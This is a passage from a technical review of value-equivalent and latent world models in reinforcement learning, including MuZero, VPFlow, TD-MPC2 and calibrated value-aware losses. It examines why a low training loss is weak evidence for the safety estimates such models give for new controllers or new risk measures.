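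Hu and Xu also trained a version of the model to predict the next latent state. On four datasets this cut the latent error by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate didn't improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one object-manipulation dataset, and from 79.2% to 0% on a cube-moving task with camera images.

The drop to 0% was a case of collapse, because this version had no stop-gradient or other safeguard. This version did better when Hu and Xu added a regulariser that keeps latent states spread out, but a gap remained. Collapse can't explain the drop to 28.0%, because on that dataset the encoder passes the state through unchanged. A second difference between the two versions may explain part of that drop. VPFlow trains its value function on predicted latent states, while the state-predicting version trains it only on real ones, so the planner relies on values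 for inputs that the value function wasn't trained on. Hu and Xu also tuned the planner for each dataset by its success rate, and kept the same planner settings when they compared the two losses with and without the regulariser.

Comparisons with other latent planners are harder to interpret. TD-MPC2 and two others scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets, in versions that Hu and Xu adapted. All three search directly over actions, and VPFlow's own planner averaged only 10.0% success across all 30 datasets when it did the same, compared with 28.0% with no search. The full planner searches over the random input of a network that imitates the recorded behaviour, which keeps its plans close to actions in the data, and it averaged 52.1%. The zeros may therefore be due more to the search method than to the latent states. The experiments do show that a planner can work well with a model whose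 latent predictions are very inaccurate.

VPFlow's values also have a flaw unrelated to the latent state. Their training targets come only from runs that reached the goal, so they don't account for the risk of failure. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 steps but puts the robot in a ditch half the time. The runs that end in the ditch contribute no target for that goal, so the shortcut looks like a reliable 10-step route.

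### What a low loss guarantees

MuZero's loss looks quite different from the definition of proper value equivalence, but Grimm and colleagues connect the two in their 2021 paper. They simplify the loss by leaving out the policy term, using squared errors and treating the search's value estimates as the network's own, $v$:

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(G_{t+k}-v(z^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r(z^k)\big)^2\Big].$$

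Let $\pi$ be the policy that collected the data and $d$ the distribution of states it visits. If a smoothness condition holds, then

$$\big\|V^\pi-\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}V^\pi\big\|_d^2\;\le\;C\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(s)\big].$$

The left side is the proper value-equivalence error for $\pi$, the mean squared change in the true value function over the visited states after $K$ Bellman updates in the model.

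The proof starts from the fact that an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the loss is at least as large as the squared errors in expected reward and expected value. The $k=0$ part of the loss limits how far $v$ is from $V^\pi$, and the $k=K$ part limits the model's error when it predicts $v$ after $K$ steps. If $v$ is close to $V^\pi$ and the model predicts $v$ with little error, it must also predict $V^\pi$ with little error.

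The constant $C$ depends on the smoothness condition, which requires the largest value error in any state to be at most $g$ times the root-mean-square error over the visited states. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=5$ and $n=10$, the formula in the proof gives $C\approx490$ in the best case, $g=1$. But if the policy visits some state once in a million steps and all the value error is in that state, $g$ has to be 1,000 and $C$ is about 100 million. States just before an accident are often this rare, so the bound is almost uninformative about them.

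The guarantee covers only one policy, but planning needs a model that is right about all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored past policies with their value functions and also trained MuZero on those values. MuZero's median score on the 57 Atari games improved by a small but significant amount.

The first step of the proof also drops the variance of the targets and of the model's predictions. In a random environment, these variances keep the loss above zero even for a perfect model. The inequality still holds, but training can lower the loss by shrinking the model's variance while leaving its average predictions wrong.

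### How sampling makes a model too certain

Suppose a machine fails on its next step with probability $p=0.3$, and the value of the next state is 1 if it has failed and 0 otherwise. The model samples a failure with probability $q$, and training adjusts $q$. Each real outcome is compared with one independent sample from the model, so the squared error is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The expected loss is the probability that they differ:

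$$q(1-p)+p(1-q)=q+p-2pq.$$

For $p=0.3$ this is $0.3+0.4q$, which is smallest at $q=0$. Even with unlimited data, the best model under this loss is therefore a model in which failure never happens.

We can see what went wrong by splitting the loss into three parts:

$$q+p-2pq=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)+q(1-q).$$

The first part is the squared error in the average, which we wanted to minimise. The second is the variance of the real outcome, which training can't change. The third is the variance of the model's own value predictions. Subtracting this third part leaves $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $q=p$.

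| Model's failure probability $q$ | Sampled loss | Model's variance | Loss minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 (truth) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves the general result. A loss is calibrated if its minimum is always a correct solution of the problem it stands in for. The losses of IterVAML and MuZero are uncalibrated when they compare real outcomes with samples from a stochastic model, because the expected loss contains the variance of the model's value predictions. The paper's remedy, CVAML, estimates that variance from several model samples and subtracts it. We can draw as many samples as we like from the model at the same state, which we usually can't do with the real system.

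Another obvious remedy is to average many model samples before comparing them with the outcome. With $N$ samples the unwanted term shrinks to $q(1-q)/N$, and the minimum moves to

$$q=\frac{Np-\tfrac12}{N-1},$$

or to zero if this is negative. For $p=0.3$ and ten samples that gives 0.278, which is tolerable. For a rare failure it isn't. With $p=0.01$ the best model still never fails at any $N$ up to 50, and with 100 samples it fails half as often as it should. So the bias is worst for just the kind of event that safety claims are about.

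To estimate the variance of an average of $N$ samples without bias, the correction should divide their summed squared deviations by $N(N-1)$. The formula in the main text of the 2025 paper divides by $N$, which is equivalent only for two samples. With four, it would subtract too much and push $q$ up to 0.37 when the true value is 0.3, and up to 0.17 when the true value is 0.01.

MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so it doesn't have this problem. But Antonoglou and colleagues extended MuZero to stochastic models in 2022 without adapting the loss to them. The 2025 paper also mentions models built on a pre-trained language model, which are stochastic because of how they produce their output.

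### When the value function learns from the same loss

MuZero uses one loss to train both the model and the value function, which creates a second problem. Suppose the model of the machine is now perfect, and we only have to learn the values of the two next states, "failed" and "working". The loss compares the value of a sampled next state with the outcome from a separately drawn real next state. Whichever state the model samples, the real outcome is a failure 30% of the time. The loss is therefore smallest when *both* states have the value 0.3, so a failed machine gets the same value as a working one.

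MuZero's full loss also includes the $k=0$ term, which trains the value function directly on the encoded real state. If that term and one unrolled step have equal weight, the two values settle at 0.65 and 0.15. They are now in the right order, but the estimated risk in the working state is 15% when it should be zero.

Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this. The corrected loss only requires the two values to have a weighted average of 0.3, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and many pairs do. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* therefore recommends using the corrected loss only to train the model, and training the value function the ordinary way, with the estimate and its target coming from the same real state.

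### Why a deterministic latent model can get the mean right

A deterministic model makes a single prediction $v$ for the value of the next state, and its expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(v-y)^2\big]=(v-0.3)^2+0.21,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the machine fails and 0 otherwise. Nothing is sampled from the model, so it has no variance of its own to reduce, and the minimum is at the correct average, 0.3.

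This requires a latent state whose value is 0.3, although the real machine has either failed or not. The 2025 paper proves that such a state exists if the state space is connected and compact, and the transition probabilities, the encoder and the value function are all continuous. The average value of the next state then lies between the lowest and highest values, and a continuous function on a connected space takes every value in between. No such state would exist if the only states were "failed" and "working", but a latent space of real numbers can contain one even if it corresponds to no possible condition of the machine.

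This settles a conjecture from work on Value Prediction Networks and helps explain why deterministic latent models do well in practice. But the theorem covers only one value function and one step, and it doesn't show that training will find the right latent state. Some risk measures also depend on how outcomes are spread around their average, which a single number can't represent.

A consistency loss can conflict with the value loss. For a deterministic model, the prediction with the lowest consistency loss is the average of the possible next encodings. If the encoder stores the robot's position, that average can be somewhere the robot never goes, such as the spot between the two lanes at the junction. If there were a barrier on that spot, both real outcomes would be safe, but the value function would score the prediction as a crash. The two losses agree for every possible distribution of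 next states only if the value function is linear in the latent state (plus a constant). An encoder may learn a space where that is roughly true, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Testing the correction

The paper tests these results on small random problems with a finite number of states, a fixed policy and known rewards. One parameter varies the transitions from nearly deterministic to nearly uniform, and restricting the rank of the models' transition tables limits their capacity. Over 1,000 random problems per setting, the corrected IterVAML loss reliably gave the lowest value error, including against a model fitted by KL divergence, except when the environment was nearly deterministic.

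The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models start out very uncertain and the value function learns the wrong values during that time. Correcting the loss helped, but training still got stuck in environments with little randomness, because it evened out the values of different states faster than it made the model more certain.

The deep-learning experiments used seven control tasks with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, the hardest in a standard collection. On the humanoid, the correction clearly improved results with the MuZero-style loss and made less difference with the IterVAML-style loss. On the dog, it made little difference with either. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog, while a deterministic model with the IterVAML-style loss did best on the humanoid. All of these agents were also trained with a consistency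 loss, and without one the IterVAML-style agents made no progress on the humanoid.

This is encouraging for the correction, but it is little evidence about hazards. The simulators are deterministic, so a loss that makes the model more certain mostly makes it more accurate. The agents also used the model to shape the shared encoder, to generate half of the next states for training the value function, and to search for actions. The score was the reward they earned, and nobody checked whether the models gave the right probability for a random event.

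### A wrong model that beats the true one

Jiang shows in Proposition 2 that a wrong model can have a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data that cover everything that matters. The proof uses a simplified loss that scores only predicted rewards, over the actions in the data.

The example can be pictured as a repair job with two steps and two actions. Whichever action is taken first, the machine then has fault A or fault C with equal probability. Pulling the left lever repairs A and pulling the right lever repairs C. A repair earns a reward of 1, and the wrong lever earns nothing. For a third fault, B, either lever earns 1/2. The data come from a worker who pulls levers at random.

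The true model samples A or C with equal probability, independently of the real fault, so its sample is wrong half the time. When the sample is wrong, the model predicts a reward of 1 when the real one was 0, or the reverse, whichever lever the worker pulled. Its expected loss is therefore 1/2. The wrong model always predicts fault B and a reward of 1/2, so it is off by 1/2 every time and its loss is only 1/4.

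| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled loss | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Loss minus the model's variance | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Reward of a worker who always picks the right lever | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reward of a worker who always picks the wrong lever | 0 | 1/2 |

Fault B never occurs in the data, but that doesn't cause the problem. Jiang points out that we could give the fault a small probability in the real system.

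The second row of the table shows that the variance correction removes the wrong model's advantage but leaves the two models tied. Both predict an average reward of 1/2 for any fixed sequence of actions, and the loss only covers fixed sequences, because training replays the recorded actions whatever state the model is in. To tell the models apart, we would need to test a worker who looks at the fault before choosing a lever.

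MuZero's other loss terms don't help. Under the random worker, all three faults have the same value, 1/2. The policy term would make things worse if its targets were the right levers. Half the time, a sample from the true model would assign probability 1 to the wrong lever, which gives an infinite cross-entropy loss. The wrong model would assign probability 1/2 to each lever, which gives a loss of 0.69.

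Better behaviour in the training data can also make the model worse. If the worker always picks the right lever, every recorded reward is 1, and a deterministic latent model can reach zero reward loss by predicting that both levers always work. Nothing in its training would then show that a worker who ignores the fault will fail half the time.

Maximum likelihood handles the original example because it compares the predicted faults with the real ones, so it would rule out a model that never predicts A or C. In deterministic environments, training with the reward-prediction loss also produces correct predictions for every sequence of actions, given unlimited data from random actions. But Jiang's Proposition 3 shows that the amount of data needed to evaluate a new policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

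## Can such a model evaluate policies it was not trained on?

MuZero's guarantee doesn't help an engineer who wants to test a new controller in the model before trying it on the real machine, because the new controller may often do things the old one hardly ever did. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's models evaluate policies that differ from the ones they were trained on.

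They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, although the paper's table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. All three environments are deterministic. They saved each agent's model at several points in training to test it later on policies from other points.

The test ignores the value network and looks only at rewards. From a state $s_t$, they compared the rewards $r$ for a sequence of $h$ actions in the real environment with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicts for the same actions:

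$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|.$$

For a policy, they took the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences it would produce. In Cart Pole the agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls, so this roughly measures how well the model predicts when the policy will fail.

On the agent's own policy, the error was near zero for the first few steps and then grew steadily with the horizon. The test covered horizons of up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths as in training. So these models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

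He et al. then tried every possible action sequence, 8 steps long in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because a trained agent's choices vary less.

No sensible controller would choose most of those sequences, so another test used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was stronger.

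Even this test is rather easy, because every starting state came from the policy in use when the model was trained. A new policy will also reach states that the old one never did.

### Why the search still works

MuZero plays well even though its models are this unreliable on unfamiliar actions, partly because the policy network guides its search. He et al. removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network's estimate at the end of each path with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution.

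In Cart Pole the unguided search worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the real rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When the guidance was restored, searching in the model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the real rules did. In Breakout it never beat the policy network.

The proposed explanation is that the policy network learns to imitate the agent's past choices, so it steers the search toward actions that are common in the data, where the model is most accurate. A check on Cart Pole early in training supports this. The guided search stayed closer to the network's policy, and the model's value errors on the simulated runs were smaller.

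The models are probably less bad in normal use than the complete failures suggest. Planning could run for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but the models were unrolled for only 10 and 5 steps in training. In Cart Pole, where unguided search partly worked, the limit was 16 steps in planning and 10 in training. He and colleagues didn't test agents with extra training losses, such as EfficientZero's consistency loss, and warn that their results may not carry over to them.

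### Covering every action but not every sequence

We can't tell from the experiments whether more data would fix the problem. Jiang's Proposition 3 describes a case where fixing it would take an impractical amount, even though the data already cover every real state and action.

In the real system, a run has $H$ steps, each with two actions, L and R. Each step has only one possible state, so the system is a chain and earlier actions have no effect. The last action earns 1 if it is L and 0 if it is R. The wrong model is a tree whose state records every action so far. It predicts the same rewards as the chain, except that choosing R at all $H$ steps earns 100.

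The data come from a policy that picks L or R at random. Every real state appears in every run, with each action taken half the time, so no policy can visit any state-action pair more than twice as often as the random policy does. This coverage is excellent, but the two models predict different rewards only for a run of $H$ Rs, which has probability $2^{-H}$, or about one in a million for $H=20$.

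Maximum likelihood would reject the tree almost immediately, because it is fitted to states as well as rewards. After an R, the tree predicts a state that never occurs in the real system, so one R among the first 19 actions is enough to rule it out.

| Recorded runs ($H=20$) | Chance of exposing the tree with the reward loss | Chance with maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.9998% |
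| 10,000 | 0.95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | Almost 100% |

For the random policy, the true average reward is 0.5 and the tree gives 0.5001. For the policy that always picks R, the true average is 0 and the tree gives 100. To apply the same construction to accidents, suppose a final R always causes a crash, and the tree predicts this correctly except after 20 Rs in a row, when it predicts no crash. A controller that always picks R then crashes every time, but the model gives it a failure probability of zero.

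Jiang unrolls the model to the end of the run. If training instead unrolled the model for only five steps at a time, as MuZero does, it would never replay all 20 actions from the start, and no amount of data would reveal the error through the predicted rewards.

The difference comes from two kinds of coverage. Maximum likelihood needs the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ to be small for every state and action, where $d^D$ is their distribution in the data. For the reward loss, the relevant quantity is a product over the whole run,

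$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the behaviour policy. In this example the first ratio never exceeds 2, but the product reaches $2^{20}$.

One could object that the coverage isn't really good, because most of the tree's states never appear in the data. Jiang grants that this is reasonable but replies that maximum likelihood succeeds with the same data. He adds that a latent model can keep the tree in its internal memory, in which case the data do cover all the real states. A consistency loss should penalize this version too, because L and R lead to the same real state but the model gives them different latent states.

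The objection leads to a useful check, based on the version of the simulation lemma that uses the states visited *inside the model*. An evaluator can run the new controller in the model and see whether it passes through states that are rare or absent in the data. The always-R policy would fail this check immediately. With a latent model, however, the evaluator has to compare the model's predicted latent states with encodings of real observations, and in MuZero the two may not match even when the model is working well.

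### What MuZero's latent states contain

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The latent state had four numbers, few enough to project into three dimensions and plot. Although no part of the loss asked for it, the encoder largely preserved the car's position and speed. It also rearranged them. States with similar values ended up close together, while states with nearly the same position and speed could end up far apart if getting from one to the other took many moves.

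They then plotted a successful run twice, once by encoding each real observation and once by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics network predict the rest. The two paths should coincide, but the predicted one went into a completely different region. This happened repeatedly, in different experiments.

The agents could still use these predictions. All of them kept solving the task when de Vries and colleagues let them see the real state only once every 10 steps. So an unfamiliar latent state doesn't prove the model has gone wrong, and a check for unfamiliar states would raise constant false alarms. Adding a consistency loss kept the two paths close together. One agent trained this way could go 200 steps without seeing the real state, though this comes from a single training run.

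*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. The decoder was trained together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Playing strength didn't change much overall. But the decoder's loss also shapes the latent states, so the decoded images may show more information than an ordinary MuZero agent would retain.

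In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects were decoded least accurately, and the ball in Breakout was missing even before the model made any predictions. Errors were also generally larger on games from early in training, when the agent played differently. The Atari agents had a consistency loss as well as a decoder, so adding losses of the kind He and colleagues left out doesn't eliminate the problem. Guei and colleagues ran a slightly different test, though, because they compared the predicted values with the network's own values for real states, not with those states' true values.

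Some of the errors are harmless to the search. In one Gomoku search tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded board was blurry, but the model still predicted a win for Black. Search also averages many predictions. In Go, this reduced the value error considerably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because most errors were in the same direction.

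Guei and colleagues show that search still converges on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero. But the error doesn't always do so, since scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move. Similarly, simulating more runs to estimate a failure probability can't remove an error that all the runs share.

### Other models, other policies

TD-MPC2, which does have a consistency loss, can overestimate the returns of even its own policy network. Its planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, while its value network estimates the return the policy network would get without the planner. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared those estimates with real returns and found them too high by 15% on a simple hopping robot, 231% on a simulated dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks. The paper attributes this to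 the planner avoiding weak actions that the policy network would take, so the data seldom include the evidence needed to correct the estimates.

The value network can also underestimate. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) repeated the measurement on another task with the simulated dog and found a smaller overestimate, which became an underestimate by the end of training. The paper also used TD-MPC2 to evaluate a much stronger policy from a related system. A version trained without the planner gave values that were far too low and nearly the same for every run. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller. These errors come from the value network, not the transition model, but they affect any evaluation that uses the value network to estimate rewards after the last simulated step.

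Robotics researchers have started testing policies in video-generating models, which they train to predict images rather than values. These models have similar trouble. *WorldGym* (2025) evaluates OpenVLA, a robot policy that had supplied part of the model's training data, along with versions of OpenVLA that have random noise added to their actions. It reports that the model greatly overestimated the noisy versions' success, although it ranked them correctly. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), the pretrained models tended to underestimate success. Fine-tuning one of them on real robot data raised the correlation between its estimates and real outcomes to 0.87.

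A model can get even the ranking of policies wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares three robot policies in several video models. When the models used only two sampling steps to generate images, those trained purely to reconstruct images ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot. Models trained to make their latent states predictable over time kept the right order.

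### Certifying a new controller inside an old model

These results make it hard to justify a safety claim that rests on an old model's estimate for a new controller. A fixed safety margin doesn't reliably help, because the errors don't always go in the same direction. Good predictions for the old controller are also weak evidence, because a model can have zero error on that controller's data while ignoring the action completely (*AnyGoal*, 2026). If a car's old controller always braked at red lights, a model could learn that cars stop at red lights, and would then predict that a controller that accelerates will stop too. Maximum likelihood can't fix this, because the data contain no example of accelerating at a red light.

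Jiang's chain is a favourable case for maximum likelihood because the state does not depend on earlier actions. Suppose the old controller braked hard at random on 1% of steps, and the new one brakes hard three steps in a row to avoid a pedestrian. Three hard brakes in a row have a probability of one in a million under the old controller. If the car's speed depends on the first two, the situation before the third is also very rare, and a model trained by maximum likelihood has hardly any data on it.

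When a controller runs inside a latent model, it has to choose its actions from the model's predicted states, so an error in the state may also lead to the wrong action. He and colleagues didn't face this problem because they chose their action sequences in the real environment and then replayed them in the model. Someone certifying an untested controller can't do that. Jiang also notes that a latent model can only evaluate policies that depend on what the encoder keeps. If a new controller slows down near children and the encoder doesn't distinguish children from adults, the model can't represent what the controller does.

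One remedy is to keep the new controller close to the old one. Lin and colleagues improved TD-MPC2 by penalising its policy network for moving away from the recorded actions. But a new safety controller is often meant to act differently in emergencies, so this remedy may defeat its purpose. Disagreement between several value networks can signal value errors, but not dependably. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, its rank correlation with the actual value error was between 0.46 and 0.68.

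The other remedy is to collect new data as the policy changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does this in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. A model that stayed fixed while the policy improved became worse at predicting what would happen next. Late in training, where it predicted the largest differences between candidate actions, its comparisons passed the paper's agreement test 53–64% of the time, compared with 88–93% for a model that kept learning (both with the same random seed). For a safety controller, collecting new data means running supervised trials on the real machine before relying much on the model's failure estimate. These trials have to include the unusual situations in which the new controller behaves differently from the old one.

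## Can a model fitted to one safety quantity be trusted for another?

An engineer may also keep the same controller but use the model to estimate a different safety quantity. For example, a model that gives the right probability that a machine eventually fails might later be used to estimate the chance that it fails on the next step. The second estimate can be badly wrong, and a short calculation shows by how much.

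In the start-up example, the eventual-failure probabilities were $V=(0,\,0.5,\,1)$. For failure at the next step, the function is $W=(0,\,0,\,1)$ and the true probability is 0.2, but models that match eventual failure exactly can give any value from 0 to 0.3.

### How much one fit leaves open

The same calculation works for any finite system. Let $m$ be the true expected value of $V$ at the next state, and $q_i$ the model's probability of moving to state $i$. The smallest and largest expected $W$ that are compatible with the fit are the solutions of

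$$\min_q\ \text{or}\ \max_q\;\sum_i q_iW_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i q_iV_i=m,\quad\sum_i q_i=1,\quad q_i\ge0.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve for thousands of states. The gap between the two answers measures how much the fit leaves undetermined.

Small cases can be solved by hand, because the lowest and highest answers can each be reached using at most two next states. Here the lowest answer comes from the row $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the highest from $(0.7,\,0,\,0.3)$. If the model matches $V$ only to within $d$, the first equation becomes $m-d\le\sum_i q_iV_i\le m+d$ and the interval widens. Matching more functions can narrow the interval but cannot widen it.

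The value-aware loss is the same across the whole interval, so a low loss is no reason to expect a trained model to be much closer to the truth than the ends of the interval are, although a particular model may be.

Errors in later states make the model's predictions worse. Suppose a degraded machine has a 10% chance of failing at each step, a 10% chance of returning to nominal, and otherwise stays degraded. Its probability of eventually failing is then one half, as $V$ requires. A model that sets both chances to 0.1% also gives one half. If that model uses the start-up row $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$, it has the right probability of eventual failure in every state, but it gives a 1.1% chance of failure within 20 steps of start-up, when the true chance is 29.9%.

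### When accuracy carries over

The new quantity is safe to compute if it is close to a rescaled version of the old one. Suppose that in every state

$$W=a+bV+e,\qquad |e|\le h,$$

and that the model's expected $V$ is off by at most $d$. Taking expectations under the model and under the truth, and subtracting, gives

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}W-\mathbb E_PW=b\,\big(\mathbb E_{\hat P}V-\mathbb E_PV\big)+\big(\mathbb E_{\hat P}e-\mathbb E_Pe\big).$$

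The constant $a$ cancels. The first term is at most $|b|d$ in size. Both averages of $e$ lie between $-h$ and $h$, so they differ by at most $2h$. The error in expected $W$ is therefore at most

$$|b|\,d+2h.$$

When $h=0$, this is the earlier result about linear combinations. For the start-up machine, the best line is $W\approx V-0.25$, which is off by 0.25 in every state, so the bound is $d+0.5$. The interval above is only 0.3 wide, but it would be 0.5 wide if the true expected $V$ were 0.5. In general, with the best choice of $a$ and $b$, the widest interval that any true row can produce has width $2h$, so no smaller constant would work.

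That bound covers a single step. Now let $V$ and $W$ be the policy's true value functions for two known rewards. The version of the simulation lemma that uses true value functions and the states visited in the model then gives

$$\big|\hat W-W\big|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(|b|\,d+2h\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an $h$ of 0.001 allows an error of nearly 0.2 even if $d=0$. For a deadline, each step adds one such term, with its own $a$, $b$ and $h$. Guaranteeing a failure probability to within 0.001 over 1,000 steps would require an average $h$ below 0.0000005.

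We can sometimes avoid this accumulation by not running the model on $W$. If the model's value $\hat V$ is within $D$ of the truth, then $a+b\hat V$ is within $|b|D+h$ of $W$. One-sided relations help too. A machine can't fail on the next step without failing eventually, so 0.3 is a valid but pessimistic upper bound on the chance of immediate failure.

Planning for a new reward has weaker guarantees. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, prove the familiar $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound for a model's optimal values, where $\epsilon$ is its largest one-step error for the reward in question. For a reward not used in training, their bound is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof of this bound allows the predicted next states to be completely wrong. No value can exceed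 $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5. In their numerical test, with $\gamma=0.9$, it is nine times the largest possible value.

### Changing the deadline, the failure or the cost

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, which the paper calls a "decision contract". A safety case may still be in use after this declaration is out of date, for instance because a regulator has changed the deadline or an accident has revealed an unlisted hazard.

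The table shows the intervals calculated for the start-up machine. Only the model's start-up row can be wrong, so these intervals are narrower than they would be for a model with errors in other states.

| New question | Function at the next state (nominal, degraded, failed) | Truth | Models that match eventual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure within 1 step | 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 | 0 to 0.300 |
| Failure within 5 steps | 0, 0.295, 1 | 0.259 | 0.177 to 0.300 |
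| Failure within 20 steps | 0, 0.493, 1 | 0.299 | 0.296 to 0.300 |
| Degraded or failed | 0, 1, 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 to 0.600 |
| Cost of 1 if degraded, 2 if failed | 0, 1, 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 only |
| Cost of 1 if degraded, 4 if failed | 0, 1, 4 | 1.000 | 0.600 to 1.200 |
| Coolant leak unrelated to failure | 0 or 1 in any state | 0.050 | 0 to 1 |

The probability of failure within a long deadline is almost the same as the probability of eventual failure, so a model fitted to one leaves little uncertainty about the other. Using a model fitted to a short deadline for a long one is riskier. A model that matches only the 20% chance of failure at the next step can divide the remaining 80% between the nominal and degraded states in any way, so its probability of eventual failure may be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Accurate predictions for short test runs are therefore weak evidence that the model will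 be accurate for a long mission.

A new definition of failure is easiest to handle when it combines old ones. If a model gives the correct probabilities of a fire and a collision, and a run ends at whichever comes first, their sum is the correct probability of failure. If both can happen in the same run, the total also depends on how often they coincide. With a 1% chance of each, the chance of at least one is between 1% and 2%. Splitting a total is harder, because a model with the correct overall failure rate of 2% may give any rate for fires from 0% to 2%.

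Turning a reward into a cost by changing its sign doesn't make the model less accurate. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if all runs have the same length, or if they go on forever and rewards are discounted. But when runs can end early, the constant adds an amount that depends on how long each run lasts, which the model may predict wrongly.

The more serious problem is a reward that mixes benefits and harms. Suppose a robot averages 0.9 deliveries and 0.1 broken parcels per trip, and its score is the difference, 0.8. A model that predicts 0.8 deliveries and no broken parcels gets the score right but both counts wrong. Fitting the two counts separately would correct them, and any weighted sum of them would then be right for the same policy. But if an engineer changes the weights and plans again, the planner will usually choose a new policy, and the counts were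 fitted only for the old one.

The coolant leak is the worst case. It can be present or absent whatever the value of $V$, so the best approximation is a constant of 0.5, with $h=0.5$. A perfect fit to $V$ therefore doesn't constrain the model's prediction of the leak at all. The colour bit in the gridworld of Wang and colleagues was just as irrelevant to the value until the second task used it to mark a hazard.

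### Planning for a new reward

Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when a planner reuses a model for a new reward. They start from decision-focused training, which picks the model whose planned policy earns the most in the real system. Many models can do equally well on one reward. Their robust version chooses among them by looking at a range of rewards $R_w=wR_1+(1-w)R_2$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_w\big[J_w(\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar w}(\theta)\ge\delta.$$

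Here $J_w(\theta)$ is the real return, under the reward $R_w$, of the policy planned in model $\theta$. Ordinary training uses the weight $\bar w$, and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable return under that weight.

In a toy example, each action moves an agent along one of two axes, by 1.5 units on the first or 5 on the second, but the model must use the same step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first coordinate, so the decision-focused model learns a length of about 1.5. The second reward has a cliff at 13 on the second axis. From position 10, a real step ends at 15, past the cliff, but the decision-focused model predicts a safe landing at 11.5. A model trained by maximum likelihood learns the average length, 3.25, and correctly predicts a fall. As the second reward gained weight, the decision-focused model's returns dropped sharply. The maximum-likelihood model's returns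 fell less, and the robust method did best.

Another experiment used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours. One reward favours shrinking the tumour, and the other penalises a high drug concentration, as a stand-in for side effects. The models were linear, and training put 75% of the weight on shrinkage. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, treatment planned with the robust model reduced the mean tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with about 20% for the decision-focused model. When more doses were acceptable, both models reduced it by about 50%. Several decision-focused models also performed very differently once the weights changed, so the training reward had not determined which model to choose.

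The robust model led to better decisions even though its predictions were inaccurate. Its typical error in drug concentration was 1.699, compared with 0.142 for the maximum-likelihood model and 3.936 for the decision-focused model. The robust model overestimates the concentration late in treatment and when it is already high, so its planner holds back doses, which suits a patient sensitive to side effects. But a doctor shouldn't use the robust or decision-focused model to check whether the drug will stay below a toxic level.

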